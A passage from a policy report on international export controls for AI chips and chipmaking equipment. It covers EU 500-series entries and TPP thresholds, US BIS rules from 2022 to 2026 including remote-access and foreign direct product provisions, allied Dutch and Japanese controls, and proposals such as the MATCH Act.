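The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens can gather. K is a constant that reflects how well the owner is assumed to use the machine, and the list sets K at 0.35. Advanced immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon, use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35. The formula gives them a smallest feature of about 50 nanometres, so they are not on the Wassenaar list under this test. Entry 3B501 uses a K of 0.25, which is closer to what factories can achieve. This lowers the result for the same machines to about 36 nanometres, and they need a licence if they can also align one layer on another to within 1.5 nanometres.

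The series also covers several steps in copying a chip. Entry 3B503 lists certain electron microscopes for photographing circuits, and 3D507 lists software that turns the images back into a design. Entry 3E505 covers technology for making gate-all-around transistors, including the "process recipes" that factories use for each production step.

### Whether 3A501 catches AI chips

Entry 3A501 in the 2025 list has three parts. Paragraph a.15 covers chips that operate at very low temperatures and paragraph b.13 covers certain signal amplifiers, both of which are used in quantum computing. Paragraph a.16 covers any integrated circuit with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The EU text defines TPP in much the same way as the US rules.

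The entry therefore does catch modern AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. But its limit is higher than the main US limit of 4,800, and some well-known chips fall between the two:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | EU limit of 6,000 | US limit of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B300** | 54,000 | Above | Above |
| **H100** | 15,800 | Above | Above |
| **RTX 4090** | 5,300 | Below | Above |
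| **A100** | 5,000 | Below | Above |
| **H20** | 2,368 | Below | Below |

The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 until the H100 replaced it, and a server with eight A100s is also below the Wassenaar speed limit. Under the 2025 list, neither speed test would require a European company to get an EU licence to export the server. The company might still need American permission, because US law applies to many American chips even when they are abroad.

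The EU entry is also simpler than the US one. It has no limit on performance density, so a designer could split a large chip into smaller ones that each stay below a TPP of 6,000. Three chips with a TPP of 5,900 would have a higher combined TPP than an H100. The entry also makes no exception for chips sold for gaming, so a sufficiently fast graphics card needs a licence.

Under a general note to the electronics category, a chip specially designed for other equipment takes the control status of that equipment. The note exempts many chip entries, but not a.16. A chip designed solely for self-driving cars might therefore fall outside the control, depending on how officials classify the car's electronics. A chip designed for AI servers should still be controlled, because entry 4A507 covers computers and circuit boards that contain at least one chip listed in a.16.

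The older list already had an entry that appears to cover AI chips. Entry 3A001.a.9 reads only "Neural network integrated circuits", with no speed threshold, so taken literally it could apply to a cheap chip in a doorbell camera. The 2025 text adds a note there referring readers to 3A501.a.16 for fast digital processors, which suggests that the drafters did not want to rely on the older wording for modern AI chips.

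Companies also need a licence to send know-how outside the EU if it is for developing or producing a listed chip. This control may matter more for Europe than the one on the chips themselves, because Europe has few factories that could make an H100 but many engineers who could help design one.

### The 2026 update and Britain's matching entries

The EU extended the series a year later with Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which has applied since 20 November 2026. According to AEB, it widened the range of integrated circuits in 3A501 and added semiconductor power switches and a type of position sensor to the same entry. In 3B501 it added equipment for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method the most advanced factories use. AEB's summary mentions no change to the TPP limit of 6,000.

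These additions are unlikely to be delayed copies of Wassenaar decisions. The chair announced no new controls on chips or chipmaking equipment in the statement on the December 2025 Plenary, and the items' 500-series numbers show that they come from outside the regime. The Commission has therefore used the same method two years in a row, after first presenting it as an answer to Russia's blocking. Each use needs commitments that satisfy Article 17, so a court ruling against the 2025 additions would probably endanger the 2026 additions too.

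Britain followed the first round within a month. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes regulations that added similar 500-series entries to the British list from 16 December 2025, leaving it broadly aligned with the EU list. Britain had already controlled some of the items since 2024. British law lets ministers control goods whose export could damage national security, so they did not need an argument about commitments.

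Alignment also keeps licensing rules consistent within the UK. Northern Ireland still applies the EU regulation, so when the EU adds an item first, a company in Belfast may need a licence that a company in Manchester does not. The 2026 update will have recreated this difference for any item Britain had not already listed.

EU countries have also kept some separate controls. Global Sanctions reported that a compilation of their national lists came out in July 2026, eight months after the first 500-series entries took effect. The common list has therefore reduced the differences within the EU without ending them.

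### A failed regime or a place to draft

CSIS wrote in late 2024 that the national controls were an early step towards a new regime, which it said was needed because Wassenaar was ineffective. Bromley and Maletta read the same events differently, noting that proposals for alternative arrangements had gained little support and that governments had discussed the controls at Wassenaar before adopting them on their own.

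There is a straightforward case that the Arrangement has failed. Members created it to agree on what to control, and they have not agreed on several of the most important new technologies. 500-series items also fall outside the rest of the system. If Germany refuses to export a quantum computer, it does not have to report the refusal under Wassenaar rules, because the computer is not on the Wassenaar list. Germany must share some information with other EU members, but Japan or Canada might never hear of the refusal. The buyer can then turn to members that have not adopted the control, since they have made no commitment to restrict the item.

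But the similarity of the new controls is hard to explain without a common source. BIS could recognise the controls of 11 countries as equivalent only because they described the same items in similar terms. The EU entries fit into Wassenaar's numbering, and the Commission could send them to the Parliament within two weeks. If governments had started from nothing in 2022, they would have needed years to reach this point, and companies would now face a dozen different definitions of a quantum computer.

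The drafting theory explains controls on AI chips less well. The United States wrote the TPP formula and published it in its own rules in 2023, two years before the EU adopted it. The entry's place in the numbering suggests that Wassenaar experts may have discussed it afterwards, but they did not invent the measure.

Drafting in Vienna also lets Russia's experts read each proposal and learn which technologies other members consider militarily important, sometimes before those members control them. Russia can then advise its own buyers to order early. Smaller meetings without Russia would avoid this, but would also exclude members such as India and Türkiye unless they were invited.

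The evidence suggests that Wassenaar now does badly at deciding on controls for contested technologies but is still useful for maintaining old entries and preparing new texts. Countries outside the group can also adopt these texts without a Wassenaar decision. Taiwan, for example, models its dual-use list on the EU's and could copy the 500-series entries from it.

However, drafting depends on experts attending meetings, and the United States may be sending fewer of them. According to SIPRI, the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and "significantly curtailed" its officials' contacts with foreign governments. The US delegation had traditionally been one of the largest at the technical sessions.

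Members still revised the list in December 2025 despite the restrictions. But the effect may take longer to appear, because a proposal can be discussed for up to three years before it reaches the list or a national law. The US licence exception is also vulnerable, because BIS has to compare other countries' controls with its own before recognising them, which is difficult if its officials rarely talk to the people who wrote them.

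## How the United States controls AI chips without the regime

Governments adopted national controls on quantum computers after Wassenaar members had discussed the controls and Russia had blocked agreement. By contrast, the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China on its own authority on 7 October 2022, and it has revised the restrictions repeatedly since. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so a rule that covered only exports from the United States would have achieved little. US officials have therefore spent much of the time since extending US law to sales between foreign companies, or persuading other governments to restrict those sales themselves.

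### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 3A090 for fast chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters now needed a licence to send either to China, and officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse them. Another new entry, 3B090, covered advanced chipmaking equipment. BIS expected the chip and computer entries alone to bring 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

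The rule also required exporters to get a licence for many ordinary components if they knew the components would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 of 32-bit performance, within about 1,180 cubic metres or less. American citizens and companies needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they supplied nothing American. BIS treated such help as possible support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that Allen and Goldston call novel.

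Earlier US controls mostly targeted military customers. In February 2015, the Commerce Department stopped Intel from selling processors to four Chinese organisations working on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which US officials linked to nuclear weapons research. Chinese military buyers could evade such controls through shell companies. Allen and Goldston cite a 2022 study finding that American firms had designed most of the advanced chips the Chinese military bought. Because exporters could not reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, BIS applied the new controls to all of China.

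### Why BIS did not wait for Wassenaar

BIS called the chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if one of the regimes adopted its own. No regime had done so by the end of 2025.

The United States said it acted alone because the controls were urgent. For chipmaking equipment, it also bypassed section 1758, the procedure Congress wrote for emerging technologies, because that would have required time for public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later explained that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts. A Wassenaar proposal could have taken three years. BIS still acted too late to prevent all stockpiling. DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model, released in May 2024, on Nvidia A100 chips it had acquired before the rule.

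The control also targeted one country, whereas Wassenaar members cannot list a chip for China and leave it unlisted for everyone else. Members do decide their own licences, so the United States could have refused every Chinese order for a listed chip. Allen and Goldston therefore overstate the restriction when they argue that the founding document prohibits controls aimed at a single country.

Russia would also have had to agree, less than eight months after it invaded Ukraine. That was enough to rule out a Wassenaar control, though Russia was probably not the only obstacle. Twenty years earlier, US auditors had found that no other member shared the American concern about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, and in 2022 Dutch and Japanese companies were still earning a great deal from selling that equipment to China.

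### Revisions from 2023 to 2025

Nvidia responded to the first rule with modified chips that fell just outside its limits. In October 2023, BIS introduced its Total Processing Performance (TPP) measure and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials would normally approve sales to most of these countries, but would presume denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country. So a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai could expect to be refused chips that an Emirati company could expect to receive. A Wassenaar entry describes goods, so it cannot distinguish between buyers in this way, and the regime's yearly cycle was far too slow to keep up with Nvidia's redesigns.

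On 2 December 2024, BIS issued two rules that added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The rules also controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors, and widened US authority over chipmaking machines from other countries. According to Allen and Goldston, this authority could now cover a foreign machine that contained any American chip. The rules counted any chip made with American equipment as American, so practically every chip qualified. Wassenaar could not have produced these rules even without Russia, because it does not name companies and gives no member authority over another's exports.

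BIS issued two more rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with easier terms for a small group of close allies. It would also have controlled the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Wassenaar members could hardly have agreed on this scheme, because it gave some members easier terms than others. Poland, a founder of the Arrangement, was outside the favoured group. Two senior European commissioners objected that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US partners.

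The other January rule concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with US controls, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. A Chinese design company, Xiamen Sophgo, had reportedly ordered chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei. The new rule stops foundries from simply accepting a customer's description of a chip. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS recognises its designer as approved or authorised, or the foundry can rebut the presumption in certain ways.

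### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration has tightened and then loosened controls on sales to China without changing the list's thresholds. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20, which the company had designed to fall below those thresholds, needed a licence. By August it was ready to approve H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 in China, and AMD could sell its MI325X there, if the government received 25%.

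The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, although its TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the main licensing threshold.

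Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders, and they may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units as they have shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the US before it can go to China. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips that meet the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The tariff probably lets the government collect its 25% when the chips arrive, which would avoid violating the US Constitution's ban on export taxes.

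Under the January rule, officials will consider a Chinese company's request for H200s to use in Shanghai on its merits but, oddly, presume denial if the company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", presumably by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software. That strategy requires China to want the chips. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the H200.

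### Why remote access escapes a list of goods

A Chinese company can use an advanced chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country. It sends data and instructions to a data centre and receives the results, which may include the weights of a newly trained model. A list control applies when a listed item crosses a border or changes hands, and here no listed item does either. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered exports of some model weights, but BIS never enforced it.

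BIS had confirmed that such rentals were legal. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software that foreign customers could run on an American server but not download. The advice made sense when cloud customers mostly ran websites and office programs. But by 2025 it allowed a company in Beijing that could not buy 10,000 advanced chips to rent them in a neighbouring country, as long as the data centre's owner was not Chinese.

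The Wassenaar list has the same gap, because it covers goods, software and technology but not computing services.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has now closed part of this gap with a new rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

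The rule controls the chip rather than the rental itself, depending on how the data centre will use the chip. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the centre, wherever it is, will give companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS decides these applications case by case.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the operator must first get an American licence, even though no chip will move. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open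 to challenge. Operators can point out that they had followed BIS's advice.

Some remote access still needs no licence. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, and BIS will have trouble checking from Washington whether rented chips are being used to rank products or to train a language model. Only linked data centres are counted together, so a Chinese developer could apparently rent 11 million TPP from each of three unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence, although it would lose much of the benefit of having the chips in one place.

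Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. None of the five belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites, as part of the background, reports of deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, after which some of the chips may have gone to China.

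BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion, saying it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status for them in the US export control system. Wassenaar, by contrast, has no penalties even for its own members.

For foundries, the rule removes some of the ways to rebut the presumption that a chip is controlled, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. A start-up in Singapore may now find it harder than one in Tokyo to have its chip made in Taiwan.

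Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. But BIS kept one change from January 2025 that lets its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips apply to sales anywhere in the world.

### A foreign chip under American law

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States treat some goods made abroad as if they were American exports. Suppose a British company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 8,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, using American machines for essential steps, and the British company sells 1,000 chips to a Malaysian cloud provider. No American company takes part in the sale, and the chips never enter the United States.

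The seller first checks whether the chip matches a US list entry. It does, because its TPP of 8,000 is above the main limit of 4,800.

Next, the seller checks the chip's connection to American technology. The rule covers a chip if it is the direct product of certain US software or technology, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such software or technology. TSMC's American machines meet the second condition, and the British company's design software might meet the first.

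In October 2022, the rule applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to China, or into a computer going there, so US law would not have covered the sale to Malaysia. The rule now covers every destination, so the chip is subject to US regulations.

That does not yet mean that the seller needs a licence. It has to look up the requirements for the particular buyer:

| Buyer of the 1,000 chips | US licence needed since November 2026? |
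|---|---|
| **Malaysian cloud company** | Yes |
| **Malaysian subsidiary of an American company** | No, if the seller reports the sale |
| **Japanese company serving Japanese customers** | No |
| **Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company** | Yes |

In the original example, then, a British company has to ask Washington for permission to send Taiwanese-made chips to Malaysia.

Under the rule, the United States does not need to persuade Britain or Taiwan to require a licence and refuse the same buyers. It claims jurisdiction over companies there directly, and they have a strong reason to obey because BIS can cut them off from American technology. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, Huawei had to abandon whole lines of business, and its revenue fell by 23% between 2019 and 2021.

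But even with legal authority, BIS may not know what is happening in a factory in Taiwan. In the Sophgo case, a customer apparently got controlled chips from TSMC by concealing who would receive them. The rule also works only as long as foreign factories need American equipment and software. Each extension of the rule gives companies another reason to replace both, which would put them beyond its reach.

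### How exemptions encourage alignment

The December 2024 rules applied US law to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea because US officials decided that the country lacked controls equivalent to the American ones. Japanese and Dutch equipment makers were exempt. According to Allen and Goldston, South Korea could receive an exemption later if it adopted equivalent controls.

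Without the exemption, a South Korean company that wants to sell a controlled machine to a Chinese factory has to apply to BIS. If South Korea adopts a matching control and obtains the exemption, the company applies to its own trade ministry instead. The South Korean government then decides whether to allow the sale, based on its own view of the customer.

The exemption is a stronger incentive than the licence exception of September 2024 because it frees an ally's own exporters from US law, while the licence exception makes it easier for allies to buy certain American goods. How much freedom the ally has in practice depends on how BIS judges equivalence. A government that required licences but approved sales Washington would have refused could lose the exemption, so it gains more control over procedure than over policy.

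### Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment

The Netherlands and Japan aligned their controls with those of the United States through negotiation, although wider American jurisdiction remained a possibility throughout. The United States could not have secured the equipment controls alone because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and Japanese companies lead in several other production steps.

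The United States began trying to persuade the Dutch well before 2022. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the danger of China obtaining ASML's most advanced machines, and the Netherlands restricted their export. In an internal memo from October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry warned that further exports would make a NATO member more likely to one day face advanced weapons built with this technology. The ministry also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner.

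The three governments reportedly reached a deal in early 2023. Japan and the Netherlands both announced new licence requirements in March. Japan's took effect in July and the Netherlands' in September, and Chinese companies used the delay to buy equipment. Allen and Goldston cite a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data showing that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of those purchases were presumably older machines that neither country planned to control, but the timing supports BIS's argument against long notice periods.

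The resulting controls were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, the former US export control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who helped Chinese factories, and would not add Chinese companies to a list like the Entity List. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore still supply items and services that their American competitors could not. Japan did not adopt a presumption of denial. Both governments said their controls were not aimed at any particular country, and a Dutch minister called her country's policy "country-neutral".

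Japan had commercial reasons for caution, since about half of its equipment makers' sales came from China in the first three quarters of 2024. Yet both Japan and the Netherlands went further over time. The Netherlands began controlling some less advanced lithography machines in September 2024 and measuring and testing equipment in April 2025, and Japan proposed in January 2025 to control 21 more items. Negotiation produced controls on machines the United States does not make, but it took years, and Washington had to accept less than it wanted.

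### Which powers allies lack

Allen and Goldston compared the powers of the United States and its main partners as of March 2025. The biggest differences concern everything other than lists:

| Power | United States | EU countries | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List items outside the regimes** | Yes | Yes | Yes | With partners, since 2024 | Yes |
| **Restrict exports to named companies** | Broad | Through sanctions | Mostly for links to weapons of mass destruction | UN sanctions | Yes, but narrower |
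| **Control unlisted goods because they will help make advanced chips** | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Restrict citizens' help for Chinese chip factories** | Yes | Not under current interpretation | Not under current interpretation | Not under current interpretation | Under other laws |
| **Control goods made abroad with their technology** | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The history of the equipment controls supports the conclusion that missing legal authority cannot by itself explain why allied controls are weaker. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany each changed their position and added controls under existing laws. Japan acted in 2023 under a law from 1949. The Netherlands used an EU provision on public security that had been available since 2021 at the latest. Germany was reluctant when US officials asked it in early 2024 to stop shipments of optical parts for advanced chip production, but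 in July it added wafer inspection and etching equipment to its national list under laws from 2013.

South Korea is a useful test because it changed its law. In the seven months after the August 2024 amendment took effect, it still did not restrict advanced chipmaking equipment outside the regimes, so fear of Chinese retaliation probably mattered more than a lack of legal authority. However, seven months is a short time to draft technical controls, so this evidence is only suggestive.

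Allied officials also told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought would require new legislation. This is an unusually direct admission that governments can find the authority for controls in existing law when they want to impose them.

The finding is less convincing for the other rows of the table. An EU country such as the Netherlands that wants to restrict sales to a particular Chinese chipmaker generally needs EU sanctions, which require all 27 governments to agree. Allies could perhaps copy the American argument that helping an advanced chip factory supports weapons of mass destruction, as Allen and Goldston recommend, but a European exporter might persuade a court that the argument stretches the law too far. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

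Allies can list chips and equipment now if they choose to, but they would need new legislation to match the American controls on companies, citizens and foreign-made goods. A sufficiently determined government would pass those laws, but if every gap in the law counts as evidence of weak will, the distinction between authority and will becomes almost meaningless.

Governments also need staff to enforce the controls they adopt. The United States allocated $222.4 million to BIS for 2024, almost twice what Germany planned for its export control office in 2025. Even so, the head of BIS said in March 2024 that the bureau's data tools were inadequate, and its licensing and enforcement staff relied on systems from 2006 and 2008.

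### What acting alone costs, and what it gains

The most familiar objection to unilateral controls is that foreign suppliers will take the business, and several companies raised it in their comments on the October 2022 rule. In its 2023 reply, BIS conceded that the controls might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity, but said it had chosen "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself.

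This was a good answer for the best AI chips and equipment in 2022. It weakens over time, because the controls guarantee customers for any Chinese company that can make a substitute. If Sacks was right about the H200, China's government may even prefer a slower domestic chip to a faster American one, in which case relaxing the controls will not win back the market. Suppliers in allied countries pose a similar problem for equipment. An American official admitted in October 2022 that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

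Commenters also doubted that the chips mattered much to China's armed forces, whose weapons mostly use older ones. BIS accepted that some weapons use older chips, but argued that China needs advanced chips for developing hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers it uses to design nuclear weapons. That justifies restricting the chips, but it does not show how much military benefit the United States gains from each commercial sale it prevents, and BIS has not published an estimate.

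Acting without the regime also causes resentment among the governments whose help the United States needs. Former US officials have reported that allies do not really understand why Washington imposed its China controls and do not see a common security reason for them. The AI Diffusion Rule made this worse by ranking friendly countries, and BIS abandoned it within four months. The H200 decision makes it hard for Washington to ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales to China for security reasons, because the US government takes a share of Nvidia's sales there. Washington can reply that lithography machines would let China make its own chips indefinitely, whereas a shipment of H200s is a one-time gain. The distinction is reasonable, but allies may still suspect that American commercial interests partly explain it.

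China has retaliated against the United States and threatened its partners. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the day after the December 2024 rules. It opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia the same week, and in January 2025 it barred exports of dual-use goods to 28 American companies, including major defence contractors. Its ambassador to the Netherlands had warned in March 2022 that China "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with US controls. BIS has said that such concerns "cannot deter" it from protecting national security, but a smaller country that sells much of its output to China cannot dismiss them so easily. Some Chinese controls now also apply abroad, so American companies may increasingly face the kind of jurisdiction that their government claims over foreign companies.

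One argument for acting alone is speed. BIS closed the loophole that had allowed sales of the H800 about a year after the original rule, while a Wassenaar proposal made in early 2023 might still have been under discussion in late 2025, and Russia could have blocked it at the end. Acting alone also let BIS withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule quickly when it proved unpopular. But this flexibility creates uncertainty for companies and allies, because a new administration can quickly abandon its predecessor's rules.

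The defence also relies on chokepoints, steps in production that a few companies dominate. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly to designs from companies such as Nvidia and with equipment from a handful of suppliers. A country that controls several of these steps can restrict the chips without a broad agreement. This would be impossible for an ordinary machine tool. But the United States does not control every step, and it needed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate in restricting the equipment.

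Unilateral controls can also lead to shared ones. The United States acted first, the Netherlands and Japan followed within a year, and in November 2025 the EU adopted an entry for AI chips that uses the American TPP measure. This very probably would not have happened if BIS had put a proposal to Wassenaar in 2022 and waited. However, the EU chose a higher threshold, and each member state makes its own licensing decisions, so the EU has not accepted American decisions about who may buy the chips.

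The November 2026 rule will test how much the United States can control through its own jurisdiction without more cooperation from other governments. Its success depends on US officials learning who rents computing time in places such as Jakarta or São Paulo, and whether those customers have Chinese parent companies. Local authorities are much better placed to find out, but they had no say in the rule and may have little reason to help, apart from the penalties BIS has threatened.

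## Proposed ways to coordinate controls on advanced chips

The United States can write its own chip rules, but it needs other governments to restrict equipment their companies make and to detect when a local data centre rents its chips to a Chinese developer. Officials and researchers have proposed several ways to organise that help, from changing Wassenaar's membership to creating a treaty with inspectors. The proposals differ in who would make decisions, what would make members comply, which governments they would exclude and why a government would join.

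### Wassenaar without Russia

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed what CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members could either expel Russia or continue without it.

Expelling Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement is close to impossible, since the Arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and Russia could block the creation of one. CSIS cites one of the few precedents, the 2016 suspension of Venezuela from Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. But Mercosur rests on treaties, one of which lets the other members suspend a state without its vote. Trying to expel Russia could also alienate other members, and the group could lose several states instead of one.

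Carrying on without Russia is more realistic. The G8 had no expulsion rule either, and after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven members met without it. The other 41 Wassenaar states could likewise agree on a list entry outside the regime and adopt it in their national controls. They would have to give up the Wassenaar name and probably the secretariat, since Russia has a say in the secretariat's budget.

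Unlike the G7 countries, the 41 Wassenaar members other than Russia do not share a view of it. India, Türkiye, South Africa and Mexico have not joined the Western sanctions and might not join a group that excludes Russia. The remaining states would be mostly those that have already adopted parallel controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and their promises would be no more binding than before. The main gain would be information, because a smaller group could easily agree to report refused licences for items not on the Wassenaar list.

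Removing Russia would also leave the other 41 members with vetoes. If three-quarters of the members could adopt a control-list entry and the rest could opt out, no single state could block it. Russia would have to agree to that change too.

### Admitting China

Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI suggest reviewing China's pending applications to Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the MTCR. They hope that small steps towards membership would encourage China to give up controls that go beyond the shared lists. They see some interest from China. In a white paper on arms control from late 2025, China stressed its work in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other three regimes, but it did not acknowledge how far its own controls have departed from the regimes' lists.

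Admitting China as a member makes sense for most dual-use goods, because China exports many of them and would promise to license exports of the listed ones.

For advanced chips, Chinese membership would defeat the purpose of the American controls, because China could veto any new entry on the control list. The other members would also share less information with each other, because they do not have to report refusing a sale to a buyer in a member state.

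All 42 members would have to approve, including the United States and Japan. China cut off the Japanese military from dual-use goods in early 2026, and approval is very unlikely for now. The EU, Australia and other middle powers could more easily follow the SIPRI researchers' advice to keep working through the regimes and not copy the American and Chinese practice of using export controls as leverage.

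### A new regime for chip producers

CSIS reports that some experts want small new regimes modelled on the G7 that would also include other technology producers, such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. A regime for chips would also need to include Taiwan. Its members could meet as often as they liked and share intelligence that they would not share with Russia.

Dissolving the Wassenaar Arrangement could undermine the laws of the many countries that rely on its list. This common objection is a good argument against closing Wassenaar, but a weak one against setting up a second group beside it. Even closure might be manageable, because governments kept using CoCom's lists for 31 months after CoCom ended.

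The legal difficulty also varies by country. Japan and Britain could adopt a new regime's list under their present laws, and South Korea probably could since its 2024 amendment. Adopting the list would be harder for the EU. Article 17 of its dual-use regulation does not name Wassenaar, so promises made in a new regime could count as the commitments the article requires. But if only the Netherlands and Germany joined, the Commission would have a weak case for binding the other 25 member states to a list they did not help write.

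The political objection is more serious. European governments worry that a new group would explicitly target China and put their trade with it at risk. A group of chip-producing countries that excluded China would look like a bloc against it, even if its members worded the controls neutrally. Europeans also want assurance that the controls would not favour American companies. In such a small group, one entry on the control list may mostly affect one company. A control on lithography machines would fall mostly on the Dutch firm ASML, and one on AI chips mostly on Nvidia. Governments could agree on a package in which each country gives up some sales, but that is harder to negotiate while the US government takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

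A regime limited to producers would also leave out the countries that chips pass through on their way elsewhere. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight. Japan's trade ministry, METI, addressed this problem in an April 2024 report, which raised the possibility of cooperating on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, all outside Wassenaar.

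These proposals leave open what would bind the members. The simplest option is another political commitment, which would produce a more up-to-date list but leave each government free to make its own licensing decisions. CoCom's members accepted vetoes over individual sales, but the Dutch reaction to a bill now before the US Congress suggests that few governments would do so today.

### The MATCH Act

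The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give U.S. allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and extend U.S. law to their companies if they missed it. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

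US agencies would identify equipment that no "country of concern", chiefly China, can make in large volumes and to a comparable standard, and list the factories in those countries that make advanced chips. American diplomats would then ask each ally that produces such equipment to stop selling it anywhere in China. They would also ask the ally to control almost all supplies to the listed factories, along with repairs, training and software updates for machines already there. Under the original bill, the countrywide ban does not cover existing foreign-owned factories in China, which matters greatly to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there.

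If an ally had not complied by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. Baumgartner offered a milder text in committee that April, the U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | Original bill | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| **Time to identify equipment and factories** | 60 days | 90 days |
| **Time for allies to comply** | 150 days | 240 days |
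| **Possible extension** | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| **Licences for listed factories** | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| **Expiry of the Act** | After 5 years | After 5 years |

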